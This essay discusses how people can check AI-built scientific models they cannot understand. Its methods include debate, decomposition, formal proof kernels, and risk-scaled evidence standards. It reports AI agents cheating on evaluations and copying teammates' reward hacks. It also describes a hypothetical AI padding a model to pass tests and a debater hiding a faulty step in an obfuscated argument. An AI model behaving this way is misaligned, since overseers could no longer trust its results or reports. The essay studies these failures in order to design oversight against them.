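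Still, LLMs do much better when they get experimental results back. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), LLMs designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In work by Anthropic, AI agents also did better than experienced researchers' ideas at reducing LLM faults that public benchmarks can measure. Both results come from AI research, where an experiment may take hours, so they are no reason to trust an AI judge's opinion about a field over ten years.

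Direct evidence also shows that such opinions can be unstable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes in the test set-up can produce very different verdicts. This is a failed consistency test, like the chess engine's. Anyone could run the same test on an AI judge of the soil model.

### Splitting the argument into pieces

Suppose the argument for the soil claim has a million steps. In recursive decomposition, someone divides it into ten parts, then divides each part into ten again, until every piece is a single step, which takes six rounds. People or AI assistants check the steps and combine the verdicts, level by level, into a verdict on the whole argument. At one minute per step, checking the steps would take about eight years of full-time work, which a large team could manage. But someone also has to confirm, for each of the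 111,111 splits, that the ten pieces together establish the part they came from.

Debate reduces the work by having a second AI system look for the error. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In a version that uses decomposition, it works like this:

1. One AI system defends the claim and splits the argument into ten parts.
2. Its opponent names the part that it considers wrong.
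3. The defender splits that part, and the two continue until they reach a single step.
4. A person judges that step.

The person now looks at one step and six splits instead of a million steps. If the opponent can find any error that exists, a defender with a faulty argument should lose.

Khan and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two LLMs argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for LLM judges. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. This is encouraging, but the judges would have understood the story if they had read it, whereas a biologist could have the entire soil model and still not understand it.

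Barnes and Christiano described a deeper problem in 2020, called obfuscated arguments. A defender may give an argument so long that the opponent cannot find the faulty step, even though it can tell the conclusion is false. If the opponent has to guess among ten parts in each of six rounds, its chance of reaching the one faulty step is one in a million.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in which the opponent estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true, instead of having to point to a single faulty part. The defender then has to challenge those estimates. They prove that an honest defender can win without far more computing power than its opponent, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Whole-cell models give some reason to doubt that biological arguments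 usually meet this condition. When Macklin and colleagues combined separately accepted measurements in one model, the simulated *E. coli* took almost three times as long to double as it should have.

A person must also be able to tell whether the list of parts is complete. Suppose the defender splits the claim that the strain will not pass its new genes to other bacteria into two parts, that it cannot pass them by direct contact and that other bacteria cannot pick up its DNA after it dies. A biologist could confirm both and overlook phages, which also carry genes from one bacterium to another. Someone who knows all three routes will notice the omission. For whole-cell models, such people exist because biochemists spent a century working out which processes a cell has. If the parts of an argument are quantities that only the AI system understands, nobody can notice that one is missing.

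If an AI system splits the soil model into modules, a program can run the modules together and compare their output with the original model's. A difference would show that the split lost something. But agreement would only show that the modules match the model, which may itself describe the bacterium incorrectly.

### When the author aims at the test

A model's author may well change the model to pass a test, whereas cells do not change their metabolism to fit a model. The test score can then be misleading even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 models and submits the one that scores highest. Suppose also that the models' true quality and the test's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The winner will score about 4.6 above average, but only about 2.3 of that will reflect its quality, and the rest will be luck. If the errors are three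 times as large, the winner will score about 10 above average, but its quality will be only about 1 above average.

An AI system may also look for the errors deliberately. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A system rewarded for fitting growth data could add any reaction that raises its score, such as the biotin-making reaction that would make *E. coli* models fit a misleading experiment. People do this too, as when contestants in the Virtual Cell Challenge enlarged their predictions. But an AI system can try far more variations than a person, and if its model is too complex to read, people may not notice which variations raised the score.

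Current AI agents sometimes cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, showed in December 2026 that agents differ widely in how often they do this. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that an AI model may then appear to have an ability when it has really exploited a weakness in the task. Cheating can also spread between agents. In the group experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that saw a teammate's cheat often copied it, even if someone had already rejected it. A team that assigns the modules of a large biological model to many AI agents therefore cannot assume that the agents' errors are independent.

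Some precautions do not require anyone to understand the output. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Efroni builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program can detect an agent that uses one. A biologist could do something similar by adding a few false measurements to the training data. A good model should miss them, so a model that reproduces them exactly has probably fitted the data too closely.

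The strongest precaution is to choose the experiments after the model is final. Once the AI system has delivered the soil model, biologists could draw 300 mutants at random, grow them and compare the results with the predictions. The system cannot tailor its model to mutants that nobody has picked yet. The model can still predict growth well and everything else badly, so the random draw has to cover the conditions in which people will use it.

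### Why proofs are easier

Mathematicians can accept a proof that no person has followed if a computer has checked it. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then rewrote the proof in formal languages, in which every step follows from fixed rules, and in 2014 programs finished checking all of it.

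Most of the software in such a project does not have to be trustworthy. A proof assistant such as Lean may use elaborate methods, including an LLM, to search for a proof, but it passes the result to a small program called the kernel. The kernel checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. People can read the kernel's code, and others can write a second kernel and check the proof with both.

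This removes most of the difficulties with the soil model. The kernel checks both the pieces and how they fit together, so nobody has to understand the split. No experiment is needed. An author who aims only to pass the check will have to produce a valid proof, since there is almost no other way to pass.

People still have to check the statement being proved. A flawless proof could establish something slightly different from what its readers believe, because a definition is wrong or the author added a convenient assumption. This check is often manageable, because statements and definitions are usually much shorter than proofs and a program can list every assumption.

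Biology has no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel, because no set of rules determines which enzymes a bacterium has. A proof can establish that a metabolic model contains no cycle that makes energy from nothing, or that a simulator solves its equations to within a stated error. These results are useful and count as verification in the narrow sense, but they apply only to the model. Laboratory experiments are still needed to test whether the real bacterium behaves the same way.

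### Track record or understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether people may believe results they cannot follow. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They don't have to survey its steps. Durán and Formanek borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

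A track record is one of their four grounds for calling a simulation reliable. The others are verification and validation, agreement between models with different structures, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which they regard as rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. Their example of agreement between models is a pair of epidemic simulations for Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations in grid cells. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the same LLM wrote all the models.

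Each ground for trust must itself be reliable. If an AI system verifies the soil model, someone needs reasons to trust that system, and then reasons to trust whatever checked it. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends. For a proof, it can end at a kernel that people can read, but for a cell model it is best to end it at a measurement that does not depend on any of the AI systems involved.

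Later work applies the same view to AI. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives people reasons to act on a result, but new evidence can overturn those reasons. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers tools that explain which features an opaque model relies on. Even a perfect explanation of this kind describes only the model. The predictions' track record against real-world observations justifies using them as evidence about the world.

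*Virtual Cell and the Illusion of Understanding*, an opinion piece, argues that a model can predict what a cell does without explaining why, and may then fail in conditions unlike its training data. It sets out five requirements for a virtual cell: the model must identify causes, give consistent results across different types of data, work in new conditions, continue to be checked against experiments, and let people trace a prediction back to its biological rationale. Biologists can test the first four without reading the model, by intervening in cells and comparing results, but the fifth requires a model that someone can read.

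*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives a different reason for wanting to understand. When a computer rejects people's credit card applications, they want a justification, not just an account of what caused the decision. A farmer whose neighbour spreads the engineered strain could reasonably want the same. A good track record is a kind of justification, but the farmer still would not know why this field will be safe.

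Some positions fall in between. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the philosopher Helen Meskhidze's argument that machine-learning models used alongside ordinary simulations in cosmology can add to scientific understanding because cosmologists already understand the simulations. In biology, a virtual cell could similarly point to an unexpected response that researchers then explain with a mechanistic model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) considers the AI's understanding rather than the reader's, and argues that anyone who tries to separate an AI system's reliable outputs from its unreliable ones will end up relying on some notion of what the system understands.

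Reliabilism seems sufficient for the soil model's growth predictions, because biologists can test as many as they like by checking whether a mutant grows. It is harder to decide how far a track record extends. Ten thousand correct predictions about growth in flasks support further predictions about flasks, but judging whether a field is similar enough takes some knowledge of mechanisms. With *E. coli*, biologists know that the substitute for *leuB* is scarce on most foods, so they can tell where a model that relies on it will fail. Nobody has this kind of knowledge about the soil model. The ten-year claim has no track record at all, because the system has never made that kind of prediction before.

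### Matching the evidence to the harm

Engineers and regulators often have to decide about models without settling this dispute. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. It sets no fixed level of accuracy. The modellers first state the question they want to answer and the exact role of the model in answering it, which the standard calls the context of use. They then rate the model's risk, which has two components:

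- **Influence** is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence.
- **Consequence** is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence has to be. The standard divides the evidence into 13 factors, including the quality of the software, the size of numerical errors, and how closely the validation experiments resemble the intended use. One of its examples is a model of how much a pump damages red blood cells. During heart surgery, a pump of this type replaces the heart for a few hours, but a patient with heart failure may depend on one for much longer. The same model therefore requires stronger evidence for the second use.

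The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a similar approach in its 2023 guidance on simulations submitted in medical device applications. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance that extends the approach to AI models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use an AI model to decide which patients can go home after taking it and which have to stay under observation. The risk is high because the model alone would make the decision and a mistake could kill someone.

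Both approaches are useful for AI output beyond human comprehension because neither requires a person to understand every step of the model. The soil model would need little evidence if biologists used it only to choose which mutants to grow next. They would see the results within days, and a bad suggestion would waste a few flasks. If a company used it to choose a strain for a sealed fermentation tank, an error could ruin a batch, and a few hundred held-out tests might be enough. The number of tests needed rises as the tolerable error rate falls, from about 300 for 1% to about 30,000 for 0.01%.

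Releasing the strain on farmland would be the highest-risk use, and nobody can collect the evidence for it in advance. Requiring stronger evidence where the potential harm is greater does not solve this problem, but if biologists cannot strengthen the evidence for the model, they can rely on it less. They could try the strain in sealed tanks, then in a greenhouse, then on one isolated field, and continue only if their own measurements at each stage show that it is dying out. They would use the model to help choose what to measure, but not to decide whether to go ahead with the release. This is slower than trusting the model, and it could still miss a harm that first appears in the eighth year.
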